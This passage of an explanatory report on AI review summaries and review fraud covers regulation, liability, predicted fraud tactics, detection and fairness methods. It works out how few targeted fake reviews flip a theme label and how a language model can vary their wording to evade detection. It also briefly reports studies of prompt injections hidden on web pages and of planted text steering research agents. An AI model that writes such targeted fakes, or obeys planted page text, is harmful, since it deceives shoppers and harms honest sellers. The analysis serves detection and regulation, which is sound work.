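A fake review of the $25 kettle described earlier cost its seller about $19, not counting any fine. The expected penalty would be about $53 if the chance of the maximum fine were one in 1,000, which would be enough to deter most sellers, but only about 53 cents if the chance were one in 100,000.

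The real chance is probably closer to the second figure. Amazon alone blocked more than 200 million suspected fakes in 2022, and the FTC has brought only a few cases:

- On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) describes this as its first step in enforcing the rule.
- In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued a company called Premium Home Service and its owner, and asked for civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*.
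- In October 2026, a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of defrauding people who sought help with sextortion, partly through deceptive reviews (Newsroom America carried the news).
- In November 2026, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, as Newsroom America also reported. The claims included suppressing negative reviews, but also broken shipping promises and misleading statements about supply chains, so it is unclear how much of the money relates to reviews.

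None of these cases seems to involve an AI summary. Many of the sellers in the Facebook groups were in China, where US fines are hard to collect.

The FTC has softened its position on software that writes reviews. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating customer reviews, and the company settled. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FTC later cancelled the settlement order on its own initiative, a step the firm calls "exceptionally rare".

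### Who is liable when a summary repeats fakes?

The FTC rule exempts a business that merely hosts reviews, which it defines as providing the technology that lets people see what customers submitted. A summary isn't something a customer submitted, so writing one arguably goes beyond hosting. But FTC staff say a platform can combine star ratings into an average without losing the exemption, and a summary also combines reviews. Their guidance doesn't mention AI summaries.

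Losing the exemption wouldn't automatically make the platform liable. The FTC would probably have to argue that the summary was a testimonial, meaning a promotional message that seems to reflect customers' experiences. It would also have to show that the platform knew, or should have known, those experiences were false. This would be hard to show if nobody had caught the fake reviews, but much easier if Amazon had already deleted them and left the summary unchanged.

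Under the staff guidance, a company's own employees may review its products if they disclose the connection. But if their reviews substantially raise the star average, the company may still break the FTC Act, because shoppers might see only the average. The same argument could apply to summaries, because a summary can pass on a review's praise without its disclosure.

British law covers summaries more directly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, bans fake reviews and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The duty also applies to false or misleading information derived from reviews, which should include AI summaries. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. After investigations under older law, Google and Amazon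 promised the authority in 2025 to do more against fake reviews.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from commissioning fake reviews and from misrepresenting reviews to promote products. A shop that shows reviews must also explain whether and how it checks that they come from real buyers. A distorted summary could count as misrepresentation, but it is less clear that an accurate summary of undetected fake reviews would.

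| | Seller who buys fake reviews | Platform whose summary repeats them |
|---|---|---|
| US (FTC rule) | Up to $53,088 per violation | Probably not liable unless it bought them or should have known |
| UK | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Probably liable if it didn't take reasonable steps |
| EU | Varies by country; the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned for some cross-border cases | Possibly liable if the summary misrepresents the reviews |

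US platforms may have a further defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects a website from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law normally protects a site that displays a customer's false review, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers text that the site's own AI writes.

Those who think Section 230 doesn't protect Amazon's review summaries point out that the law excludes anything the website helped to create, and that Amazon runs the language model that generated the summary's wording. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's original sponsors, have both said it shouldn't protect the output of generative AI.

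A federal appeals court ruled in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) that Yelp didn't become the author of users' reviews by turning them into a star rating. A platform could argue that a summary does the same thing in words, so Section 230 should protect it too. This argument is strongest when the summary is faithful, because any falsehood then came from the reviewers, as when 20 of them are paid to praise a kettle's lid falsely and the summary repeats the praise. It is weaker when the model invents a safety feature, since the platform's own software produced that claim. Section 230 may therefore protect platforms best in the typical case of review fraud, where the false claims are already in the reviews.

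### Could a slanted summary count as deception?

The FTC can also act against a deceptive practice that its review rule doesn't cover. Under its 1983 test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent.

Quan and Shen argue that AI summaries may meet this test. They say the positive slant they measured misleads people who rely on summaries and gives bad hotels an advantage over good ones. They add that a label saying AI wrote the text may not be enough to fix the problem.

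The best reply is that they haven't shown the summaries to be misleading. As explained earlier, their scoring program would produce about the same gap even for a summary that reflected the reviews in exact proportion. The star rating usually appears near the summary, and a reasonable traveler may expect a short summary to be blander than an angry review.

The other parts of the test are easier to meet. The Trip.com experiment showed that summaries affect bookings, so their content matters to buyers. A regulator would probably have a stronger case if it pointed to a specific omission rather than to average tone. If a summary praised a kettle but left out repeated complaints that its lid had scalded people, the problem would be obvious without a sentiment score. FTC staff already warn that hiding negative reviews at the bottom of a page may be unlawful.

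### What happens when a platform labels a summary

Some governments require labels on AI-written text. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested the effect of labels in a nine-month experiment on a large car-sales platform in Asia. They randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups of similar size. One group saw no summary. The others saw either a balanced summary or one listing only strengths, with a label crediting AI, a label crediting a human editor, or no label.

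| Summary | Label | Viewed cars for which users requested an appointment | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Balanced | Human | 2.41% | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human | 2.70% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

The AI label on balanced summaries increased requests for a dealer appointment by about 18% but cut purchases by almost half. Choi and colleagues think users believed that AI had processed a large number of reviews, so they took both the strengths and weaknesses more seriously. The weaknesses then mattered more when users decided whether to buy, at an average price of about $62,000.

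The researchers treat the lost purchases as a cost of labelling. They were a cost to the platform, but some buyers may have avoided a car that didn't suit them. The experiment didn't measure whether buyers were satisfied.

The label's effect depended on the summary's content. When the summary listed only strengths, there were 87 purchases with the AI label and 85 without it. The slides say that disclosure boosts purchases in this case, but the difference is very small. A platform that has to label its summaries could therefore protect its sales by leaving out the weaknesses. Shoppers might then know that AI wrote the summary without learning that the car is expensive to maintain.

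This risk seems greater in China, where rules in force since September 2025 require both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. The EU's rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, start in August 2026, according to Choi and colleagues. They require a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, but a visible notice only on text that informs the public about matters of public interest, which a summary of kettle reviews probably doesn't. Shoppers can't react to a mark they don't see, so the experiment offers little evidence about the EU's rules. It also offers little evidence about cheap goods, because few people would agonize over a $25 kettle as they would over a car.

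## How is review fraud likely to shift, and what traces will it leave?

Sellers will probably start aiming fake reviews at particular themes, because a few mentions of the right theme can change a summary while hardly moving the star average. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening yet, so the predictions below are inferences from the condition given earlier, that a fake review pays if the profit it brings in exceeds its price plus the expected cost of getting caught (*w* × *v* > *c* + *q* × *L*).

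### Three reviews can flip a label

Suppose 12 of the kettle's 100 reviews mention durability, seven negatively and five positively. If the shop labels each theme by simple majority, durability gets a negative label. Three more reviews that praise durability make it eight against seven, and the label turns positive. If all three give five stars, the star average rises only from 4.12 to 4.15. (The exact figure is 4.146, so a shop that shows one decimal place would still display 4.1.)

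The three fake reviews cost $57 at about $19 each, which the seller would recover with about seven extra sales. A positive label for durability might well bring in that many buyers. The change in the star average alone would do so only if a whole extra star were worth about 280 sales.

Platforms don't publish their exact labelling rules, so a real label may be harder to flip. Amazon also has a neutral label, and it may show a green check mark only when well over half of the mentions are positive. If the required share is *t*, and *P* of a theme's *N* mentions are already positive, the number of extra positive mentions needed is

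*k* = (*tN* − *P*) / (1 − *t*)

rounded up. For the kettle's durability label, this gives:

| Share of mentions that must be positive | Extra positive mentions needed | Cost at $19 each |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 3 | $57 |
| 60% | 6 | $114 |
| 70% | 12 | $228 |
| 80% | 23 | $437 |

Under an 80% rule, the 23 fakes would change the label and also raise the star average to 4.28.

### Praise aimed at disputed themes

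The first prediction is that fake praise will concentrate on themes where genuine customers disagree. Sellers have adapted their fraud to the way reviews are displayed before. Amazon (2024) describes a lawsuit against AMZ Mastery, a broker it accuses of selling fake "Helpful" votes along with fake reviews. Those votes move a review up the product page, which matters to a seller when shoppers read from the top.

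Amazon lets shoppers open the reviews behind each theme, so a seller can easily find a disputed theme and count how many additional favorable mentions its label needs to turn positive. The sellers in the Facebook groups already told reviewers what to search for and asked for long reviews with photos, so asking them to mention the hinge would be a small addition.

Later genuine reviews could reverse the false label. If customers keep complaining about durability at the same rate, the next 12 genuine mentions will add five positive and seven negative ones, bringing the count to 13 positive and 14 negative. At 12 mentions per 100 reviews, that would take another 100 reviews. Products in the Facebook study got about six reviews a week before recruiting began, so the false label could last about four months.

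Researchers could test this by looking for bunching, a pile-up of cases just past a threshold. Under a majority rule, themes with eight positive and seven negative mentions should be clearly more common than themes with seven positive and eight negative. Products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, should show no bunching. If a large sample of other sellers' products also shows none, the prediction is wrong. Improving the hinge wouldn't cause bunching, because real customers wouldn't stop praising it once positive mentions outnumbered negative ones.

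### Fewer fakes per product

Once a label has turned positive, another favorable mention adds very little. A seller who mainly wants the label therefore has reason to buy just enough fake reviews to flip it, and to choose products that have few reviews or a label close to the threshold. Campaigns would become smaller and more selective.

Star ratings without text make this more likely. Fortune (2024) reports that Amazon introduced one-tap ratings at least partly to make it harder or more expensive for fakes to shift a product's overall rating. But one-tap ratings don't protect a summary. Suppose the kettle also has 300 of them, averaging 3.9 stars. Three fake five-star reviews now raise the overall average by less than 0.01 stars, but they still flip the durability label.

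However, the star average still affects search results and shopping assistants' choices, so sellers may keep buying as many fake reviews as before but tell reviewers what to mention. Cheaper campaigns might also attract sellers who couldn't previously afford one, so the total number of fakes could rise even if each product has fewer.

Researchers could test this prediction by returning to the recruitment groups and tracking the products again. In 2020, recruiting brought in about five extra reviews a week. If campaigns for products with summaries still bring in that many, or are no more common where a label is close to changing, sellers aren't behaving as predicted.

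### False complaints where an assistant picks one option

Attacks on rivals should become more common where an assistant recommends a single product or company. A seller gains little from slightly lowering one competitor's rating, but a great deal if the assistant rules that competitor out. In tests by Zendel and colleagues, false safety warnings led to a competitor being ruled out far more often than other complaints did.

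The content of false complaints should change too. The researchers' warnings blamed hazards on the company's own choices, such as supplying broken equipment to save money, and described attempts to cover up what had happened. If sellers learn that such claims work, false complaints should focus less on slow service and more on hazards that companies knowingly create.

On Amazon, three fake verified reviews attacking a rival's $25 kettle would cost about $80 including sales tax, compared with $57 for three favorable fakes. That difference alone probably wouldn't deter a seller with only one serious rival. A stronger reason to doubt that such attacks will increase is that a corroboration requirement would make them less effective. Genuine reviews alone may not be enough protection. In the tests, they made up about three quarters of the page, but false warnings against legitimate companies still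 succeeded more than half the time. The evidence from Trustpilot that attacks have already increased is weak.

A platform could test the prediction by introducing an assistant that names one option in some cities and several in others. If false safety complaints don't increase more in the single-option cities, single recommendations aren't encouraging attacks. Outsiders would find this hard to measure because they can't tell which complaints are false.

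### A move to pages without purchase checks

Amazon summarizes only verified reviews, but an outside AI assistant may also read forums and review sites where anyone can post. Fake posts there cost almost nothing, so sellers who want to influence outside assistants will probably post more of them.

Deep-research agents, which search many web pages and write a report, already depend on user-written pages. Zendel and colleagues cite tests by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov in which agents retrieved the same user-written page in up to 48% of queries on a topic. When about a dozen words were added to a page, they reached 38% to 51% of the reports that retrieved it. If both results applied to one page, the added words would reach at most 18% to 24% of all reports on the topic.

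People also already plant text for AI systems to read, though not often. In another study that Zendel and colleagues cite, Khodayari and others crawled 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed prompt injections on 11,700 pages, about one in 100,000. Most were in parts of the page that human visitors don't see. These were instructions rather than fake reviews, so they show only that some people have started to write for AI systems.

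Retailers may unintentionally speed up the move of review fraud to pages without purchase checks. Android Authority expects more retailers to restrict access to their reviews to stop AI companies from collecting them. An outside assistant that can't read verified reviews has to rely more on pages without those checks.

Amazon's chief executive says few people do much shopping through outside assistants for now, so sellers may not bother. Forum regulars may also notice a newcomer who keeps recommending one kettle. The prediction is wrong if recommendations from new accounts grow no faster on forums that assistants often cite than on similar forums they rarely cite.

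### Stars and text that disagree

Sellers had to buy five-star reviews to raise their average, but they need only favorable text about a theme to change its label. For example, three four-star reviews that praise the kettle's durability but complain about its short cord would flip the durability label and leave the star average at 4.12.

Such reviews might also arouse less suspicion. Meng and colleagues cite research in which readers found reviews with both praise and criticism more credible. A rival could use the same approach in reverse by mentioning a dangerous lid in a five-star review. The kettle's seller would be less likely to report it, since businesses mostly flag one-star reviews.

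Sellers have good reasons to keep demanding five stars, though. They can check a star rating at a glance before paying the refund, while checking the text takes longer. They would also lose most of the gain in the star average if a fake review gave four stars instead of five.

Genuine customers often write grudging five-star reviews, so a mismatch between stars and text doesn't prove fraud. In the archive that Zhai and Ching studied, fake reviews were already worded slightly more favorably than other reviews with the same stars. The useful measure is therefore how the mismatch changes over time. Researchers could use reviews from before August 2023 to estimate how favorably customers who give each star rating usually write about each theme. The prediction is wrong if the gap between that estimate and the text of later reviews hasn't grown more for disputed themes than for settled ones.

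### The faker's dilemma

Fake reviews that repeat one theme carry more weight in the summary, but they leave a pattern. A seller who varies the themes to hide this pattern has to buy more fake reviews to get the same effect.

In the kettle's first 100 reviews, 5% praise durability. The table shows how many fakes the seller needs for three favorable mentions, depending on how many of the fakes praise it:

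| Share of fakes that praise durability | Fakes needed | Cost | Compared with the rate in existing reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | $57 | 20 times |
| 50% | 6 | $114 | 10 times |
| 25% | 12 | $228 | 5 times |
| 5% | 60 | $1,140 | The same |

The seller would have to buy 60 fakes instead of three to avoid leaving an unusual pattern of themes. That many fakes would be easy to notice in other ways, because they require more accounts and payments and create a bigger jump in new reviews.

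But a small campaign may not need to hide its theme. If 5% of reviews praise durability, three ordinary reviews in a row will all praise it by chance about once in 8,000 times. A shop that checked one such set of three on each of a million products would get about 125 false alarms, or about 1,000 if it checked eight equally common themes. The shop couldn't reasonably delete reviews on that evidence alone. The dilemma is therefore much milder for a seller who needs three mentions than for one who needs 23.

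### Can a language model hide a repeated theme?

A language model can make the same claim in many fake reviews by giving different details in each. Reviews praising a kettle's durability might say that it survived a fall, that its hinge is still tight after a year, or that it has outlasted two other kettles. A search for repeated phrases would find none.

However, these reviews change the durability label only if the summarizer classifies all three as being about durability. The shop can then use the same software to group them. A seller can use a language model to avoid repeated wording, but can't hide the shared theme from the shop without making the reviews useless for changing the label. An outsider with cruder software may miss the theme too.

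The shop still has to decide whether repeated claims are suspicious, since honest buyers of a sturdy kettle will also praise its durability. Fraudsters may not need repetition when an assistant reads the full text of reviews, because one detailed claim may be enough to change its answer. Requiring corroboration partly restores the risk of detection, because a false claim then needs several supporting reviews. A language model can write these in different voices, but it cannot give each reviewer a separate history as a customer.

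### Traces that fade and traces that last

A review's wording is becoming less useful as evidence of fraud. Meng and colleagues point out that anyone can turn published advice on spotting fakes into advice on writing them. Genuine reviews often contain typing errors and half-finished thoughts, for example, but a faker can ask a language model to include them.

Payments should remain good evidence, because sellers still have to reward reviewers somehow. A platform can't usually see a refund that a seller sends privately through PayPal, but legal action can expose these arrangements. Amazon says it acted against 115 brokers over two years. In 2025 it joined Tripadvisor in suing the operators of Comprarerecensioni.it in Milan, whom they accuse of offering incentives such as refunds for five-star reviews. A broker's payment records could connect many sellers and reviewers, however convincing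 the reviews are.

Reviewers' accounts and the timing of reviews will also still help detect fraud, but less so if campaigns are smaller. Three new reviews in a week probably won't stand out on a kettle's page the way twenty might.

Links between products would weaken even more. In the earlier example, two sellers each recruited 20 reviewers from a Facebook group of 16,000, and about one pair of such products in 40 shared a reviewer. If each seller recruited only three, the figure would fall to about one pair in 1,800. That is lower than the rate for ordinary products with 100 reviewers each, where one pair in 1,000 would share a reviewer by chance.

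This evidence of shared reviewers lasts only if sellers draw on the same small supply of accounts. If just 500 accounts look convincing enough, about one in 56 pairs of sellers will share a reviewer even when each seller recruits only three. Platforms can therefore best preserve this evidence by making convincing accounts hard to get.

### Recomputing the summary

Summaries create a new kind of trace. A platform can remove a suspicious group of reviews, generate the summary again and see what changes. If *S*(*R*) is the result from all the reviews, such as a theme's label or the star rating the summary implies, and *G* is the suspicious group, its influence is

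*S*(*R*) − *S*(*R* without *G*)

The platform has to remove a whole group of reviews at once, because removing them one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the seller buys five fakes that praise durability, so the kettle has ten positive and seven negative mentions. If the platform removes any one fake, the count is nine to seven and the label stays positive, so each fake seems to have no influence. If it removes all five, the count is five to seven and the label turns negative.

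Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, faced the same problem when measuring how much each source contributes to an AI summary. They wanted to pay the sources fairly rather than to detect fraud. They used the Shapley value, which averages a review's contribution over every possible combination of the other reviews. If two reviews contain the same useful information and a third contains none, the first two each get half the credit. Scoring the reviews by removing one at a time would give all three no credit.

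The researchers tested the method on 24 Amazon products, with two questions about each. A language model answered each question from the eight most relevant reviews. It had to summarize all 255 possible combinations of those reviews, which cost about $1.30 per question. With 100 reviews, the number of combinations would have 31 digits, so they grouped reviews with similar meanings and treated each group as a unit, which made the calculation much cheaper.

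A fraud test is simpler because the platform already has a group of reviews to test and needs only summaries with and without them. It should generate each version several times, since a language model can write different summaries from the same reviews. In the Amazon tests, about 53% of the random variation came from writing the summary and 47% from having a model score it. Generating each version 20 times would cost about 20 cents at the rate in that study, though a summary of 100 reviews would cost more than one of eight. Amazon's theme labels come from older methods and may not vary from run to run, so they should be easier to test.

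The test can't show that reviews are fake, because removing three genuine reviews that praise durability would change the label just as removing three fakes would. The platform therefore has to choose the group for some other reason, such as links between the accounts, and compare it with random groups of the same size. With the three fakes included, the kettle has 103 reviews, and eight of the 15 mentions of durability are positive. Removing the three fakes produces a negative majority, while removing three reviews at random does so only about once in 70 tries.

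A result like that would be a good reason to investigate the accounts more closely. Sellers can't easily avoid it by rewriting their fake reviews, because fakes that don't change the summary aren't worth buying. But they can try to keep the accounts unconnected, so that the platform never groups the fake reviews together.

### What outsiders can still check

Amazon can run this test exactly because it has the reviews, the accounts and the summarizer. Outsiders can only approximate it with their own software and the reviews they can collect.

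Shoppers used to have a simple version of this for star ratings. Firefox's Review Checker, which used Fakespot's technology, graded the reliability of reviews on Amazon, Best Buy and Walmart. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the tool also calculated an adjusted rating from only the reviews it considered reliable. If it had correctly excluded the kettle's original 20 fakes, it would have shown 3.9 stars instead of 4.12. The adjusted rating was an estimate, because no outsider could be sure which reviews were fake, but shoppers could see how much the doubtful reviews changed the rating.

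Mozilla closed Review Checker on June 10, 2025, and the rest of Fakespot on July 1, two years after buying Fakespot. In *Investing in what moves the internet forward*, Mozilla said Fakespot "didn't fit a model we could sustain". Other checkers, such as RateBud, remain.

Amazon's safeguards against data collection have also made it harder to get the reviews. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Limits How Many Reviews Shoppers Can Read* reports complaints on Reddit dating back to February 2026. According to TechSpot, affected shoppers see only eight reviews per product and can't sort or filter them. Amazon says such cases are isolated. If the eight were chosen at random from the kettle's 103 reviews, they would include about one mention of durability on average, and the chance that they included all three fakes would be about one in 3,200.

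The review archives available to researchers have gaps. The public collection that Ye and Yoganarasimhan used contains more than 571 million Amazon reviews, but it ends in September 2023, a month after Amazon introduced its summaries. Researchers can use it to learn what reviews looked like before the summaries, but not to test how fraud has changed since. Lerman and colleagues got their Trustpilot reviews from a commercial data provider, and that dataset isn't public.

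Approved researchers can also use the EU's Digital Services Act to request data from very large platforms for studying systemic risks in the EU. The data catalogue that Amazon (2025) published in October covers subjects such as counterfeits, unsafe products and complaints, but doesn't list customer reviews or reviewer accounts. A researcher might still ask for this data, but would have to explain why review fraud is a systemic risk.

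A platform that shows only summaries would also get fewer reports of suspicious reviews from ordinary readers. Someone reading a page of reviews can notice that five people posted on the same day, or open a profile and find praise for 30 unrelated products, but a summary that shows only "Durability" with a green check mark hides both signs. Ye and Yoganarasimhan warn that systems based on reviewers' reputations weaken when people stop reading and rating individual reviews.

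### Could summaries make fraud pay less?

All these predictions assume the summarizer counts a fake review until the platform deletes it. A summarizer that gave less weight to suspicious reviews could make fraud less profitable than it is with a plain star average.

If the summarizer gave each of the three new fakes 30% of the normal weight because the accounts look doubtful, together they would add 0.9 positive mentions. Durability would then have 5.9 positive mentions and seven negative, so the label would stay negative. The seller would need seven fakes instead of three to change it. If the summarizer instead counted all linked accounts as one source, the positive total could never exceed six, however many fakes the seller bought from them.

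A platform can discount a review in its summary on weaker evidence than it would need to delete it, because the customer's words remain on the page. It can also discount the review immediately, whereas in the Facebook study Amazon usually deleted reviews after the campaign was over. Sellers might not know that their fake reviews had failed. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that hiding how a system selects its sources makes the system harder to manipulate, although a seller on Amazon can still watch the labels.

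A platform can also discount suspicious reviews without a summary, by giving them less weight in its star average, and Yelp already leaves "not recommended" reviews out of its ratings. But discounting also affects some honest reviews, especially those from new customers whose accounts have little history, and platforms have only a weak financial reason to discount reviews well.

Sellers' requests to the reviewers they recruit would help show how the market for fake reviews is changing. In 2020, sellers wanted long reviews with photos. If AI summaries have made review text more valuable, recruitment posts should now name the themes that reviewers must mention. If summarizers successfully discount fake reviews, sellers should care less about the text and accept five-star ratings without any.

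## What should a summarizer do to reflect real opinion?

A summarizer should report what genuine reviewers think about each theme, in the right proportions, and give little weight to reviews that are probably fake. Researchers have found ways to make summaries match the balance of opinion in the reviews more closely. But their methods treat every review as genuine, so on a page full of fakes, the summary would reflect the fake opinions more closely too.

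### Whose opinion?

"Real opinion" could mean the opinion in the posted reviews, in the genuine reviews, or among everyone who bought the product. Most buyers never write a review. *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales* (Choi, Kim and Seo, 2026) studied the 152 top-earning products of a South Korean clothing retailer and found that about 9% of purchases led to a review.

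Suppose the kettle's 80 genuine reviews come from 900 buyers, which is also about 9%, and that eight of them complain about a leaking lid. How common the leak appears depends on whose opinion the summary represents:

| Group | With a leaking lid | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted reviews, including 20 fakes | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Genuine reviews | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| All buyers, if one in five with a leak wrote a review | 40 of 900 | 4% |
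| All buyers, if one in 20 with a leak wrote a review | 160 of 900 | 18% |

A summary of all buyers' experiences might call the leak rare or common, depending on a number the shop doesn't know. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write reviews. Reviews therefore probably overrepresent leaks that ruin a worktop and may underrepresent slow drips.

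The shop could ask more buyers for reviews, but the reviewers may still not be representative of buyers. In October 2019 Steam, a store for PC games, began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Players who give up on a game before then never get the request. The number of reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour point. Once Steam began asking, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just after that point as just before it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at that point grew by 6.6 percentage points.

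The extra reviews also made fixed labels less sensitive. Among reviews written just after three hours of play, a rating label with fixed boundaries responded to 42% of downturns before the change but only 12% afterwards. (The researchers identified downturns from reviews written in the first two hours.) A shop that starts asking for reviews may therefore need new thresholds for its theme labels.

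Well-timed and well-worded requests for reviews could make the reviews more representative, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which requests brought in more moderate opinions. But requests seem to work worst for new products. At the Korean retailer, they had almost no effect on products with no reviews, where one more review would have helped later buyers most.

Even a survey that every buyer answered would leave out people who never wanted the product. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) calls this acquisition bias and distinguishes it from underreporting bias, which occurs because buyers with middling experiences tend not to write reviews. Acquisition bias matters less to someone already considering a kettle, since they probably resemble other kettle buyers.

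Most shops can realistically aim to reflect the opinion of genuine reviewers, so the summary should make clear whom it represents. Amazon's heading "Customers say" suggests all customers, so "Reviewers say" would be more accurate. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) goes further and proposes interfaces that show readers which experiences are overrepresented. A shop could also compare reviews with returns, which it records for every buyer. If many people return a kettle because of its lid but few reviewers mention the lid, a summary of the reviews will understate the problem.

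### Matching the shares on each theme

A summary is proportional if the positive and negative shares it conveys on each theme match those in the reviews. If a theme has *P* positive and *N* negative mentions, the correct positive share is

*p* = *P* / (*P* + *N*)

If *q* is the share a reader would infer from the summary, the error is |*q* − *p*|. A shop could measure *q* by showing people only the summary and asking how many of every ten reviewers liked the kettle's durability. In the earlier example, five mentions of durability were positive and seven were negative, so the right answer is about four. Readers could work that out from "five of 12 reviewers who mention durability praise it", but not from a red or green label.

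Some existing measures of summary quality don't test this. *OpinioRAG* (2025) checks whether the tone of each theme matches the dominant sentiment in the reviews, so "reviewers complain about durability" would pass whether seven of 12 complained or all 12 did. *FactSim* (2026) rewards a summary for including the facts that appear most often in the reviews and leaving out those that rarely appear. That favors repeated praise and would penalize a summary for mentioning the only report of a dangerous fault.

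A common measure of fairness, Proportional Representation, requires a summary's mix of opinions to match the mix in the reviews. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that this measure can reward repetition. Suppose two thirds of reviews are positive and mostly praise the same two things, while the rest are negative and raise four different complaints. To make two thirds of its statements positive, a summary may have to repeat the praise and leave out complaints.

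Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks whether the summary covers positive and negative reviews equally well. Software splits the summary into simple statements and estimates the chance that each review supports each statement. If *c* is the average chance for all reviews and *c*ₖ is the average for reviews with sentiment *k*, the unfairness score for *K* kinds of sentiment is

(|*c*₁ − *c*| + … + |*c*ₖ − *c*|) / *K*

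with the sum running over all *K* kinds. Zero is perfectly fair.

For example, a kettle might have ten reviews, six favorable and four unfavorable. Five of the favorable ones praise its speed. Two of the unfavorable ones mention the leaking lid, and the other two mention the short cord. The summary "It boils quickly, but the lid leaks" makes two statements. Pairing each favorable review with each statement gives 12 pairs, and the review supports the statement in five of them, or 42%. For unfavorable reviews, the review supports the statement in two of eight pairs, or 25%. The unfairness score is 0.083. If the summary also mentions the cord, the percentages become 28% and 33%, and the score falls to 0.028. The fairer summary has two complaints and one compliment, although most of the reviews are favorable, because the complaints are more varied.

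This gives Equal Coverage some accidental resistance to fraud. If a seller adds four fakes that all praise the speed, Proportional Representation would raise the required share of favorable statements from 60% to 71%. Under Equal Coverage, the three-statement summary needs no more praise because its coverage is already 30% for favorable reviews and 33% for unfavorable ones. But the measure doesn't check whether "most" or "a few" is the right word, and a fake that praises something new would still give the summarizer a reason to cover it.

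Li and colleagues also define Coverage Parity, which averages the deviations over many summaries, keeping their plus or minus signs. The deviations cancel out if a system slightly favors praise in half of its summaries and complaints in the other half, but not if it always favors praise. A shop with millions of products needs this second measure because a slant too small to notice on one page could affect every page.

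The researchers tested 13 language models on sets of eight Amazon reviews. The fairest model scored 0.068 on Equal Coverage, where lower is fairer, while sentences picked at random from the reviews scored 0.062. Random sentences would make a poor summary, but the result shows that fluent writing doesn't guarantee fair coverage. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

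### Training a model to be fair

Training can make a model's summaries more proportional. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes one method, called FairPO. The model first summarizes a set of reviews, and software identifies the sentiments that the summary overrepresents and underrepresents most. The model then writes two more summaries, one from the set minus a few reviews with the overrepresented sentiment, and one from the set minus a few with the underrepresented sentiment. The fairest and least fair of the three summaries form a training pair, which is used to make the model more likely to write summaries like the fairest one. Pairs that correct a slant found across many summaries get extra weight.

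On Amazon reviews, FairPO reduced the Equal Coverage score of three small open models by 14% to 26% and their Coverage Parity score by 78% to 84%, so it was much better at removing a consistent slant than at making each summary fair. When people compared 30 pairs of summaries, they judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the one from ordinary preference training fairer in nine. FairPO didn't noticeably harm fluency, relevance or accuracy.

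Each summary covered only eight short reviews, and the researchers measured sentiment for whole reviews rather than for each theme. A model could therefore pass this test and still misstate what people think about a single feature, such as the kettle's lid.

### Giving the model the counts

Another approach changes only the instructions. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) asked models to work out how many reviews were positive and how many negative, then write a balanced summary that reflected those numbers. Psychologists have found that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities, and the researchers wanted to see whether language models do too.

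The counting instruction alone made all five models underrepresent opinions in review summaries slightly more. When the researchers also told the models to think step by step, underrepresentation fell by about 2% to 5% in four models and rose by about 3% in the smallest, Llama 3-8B. In one example, that model skipped the counting.

Summaries were fairest when the researchers put the true counts in the instructions. They treat this as an ideal, because ordinary users rarely know the counts. A shop knows them at least approximately, since its software already scores the sentiment of each theme. The shop should calculate the counts, give them to the model, and check that the finished summary agrees with them.

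Shops that shrink their models to save money should retest them. In *Less Is More?* (2025), the same three researchers found that removing more of a model's parameters generally made its opinion summaries less fair, sometimes even when ordinary quality measures held up.

### Choosing a representative subset

A summarizer can also pick a small, representative set of reviews before writing. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, classified reviews by sentiment, topic and emotion, then tested three ways to choose a subset with the same mix as the full set. The simplest ranks reviews by relevance and takes them in order, skipping any whose category is already full. If 30% of all reviews are negative, for example, a subset of 20 has room for six negative ones. The other two methods add one review at a time, choosing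 the one that best combines relevance with a matching mix.

With 20 reviews per Amazon product, summaries from these subsets scored 0.86 to 0.87 for similarity to a summary of all the reviews, compared with 0.76 for random subsets. A score of 1 would mean identical meaning. The model had to read fewer than 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text, instead of more than 28,000. The chosen reviews contained at least 50% more text than the random ones, which may explain some of the advantage, but the researchers report that their methods also did better when the amount of text was the same.

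The relevance score tends to favor fake reviews. It counts how many of the most common topic words a review contains, so it favors long reviews that praise the usual things, and fake reviews tend to be like that. If each of the kettle's fakes were 1.9 times as likely to be chosen as a genuine review, which is the ratio of theme mentions in Zhai and Ching's data, a subset of 20 would contain six or seven fakes instead of four.

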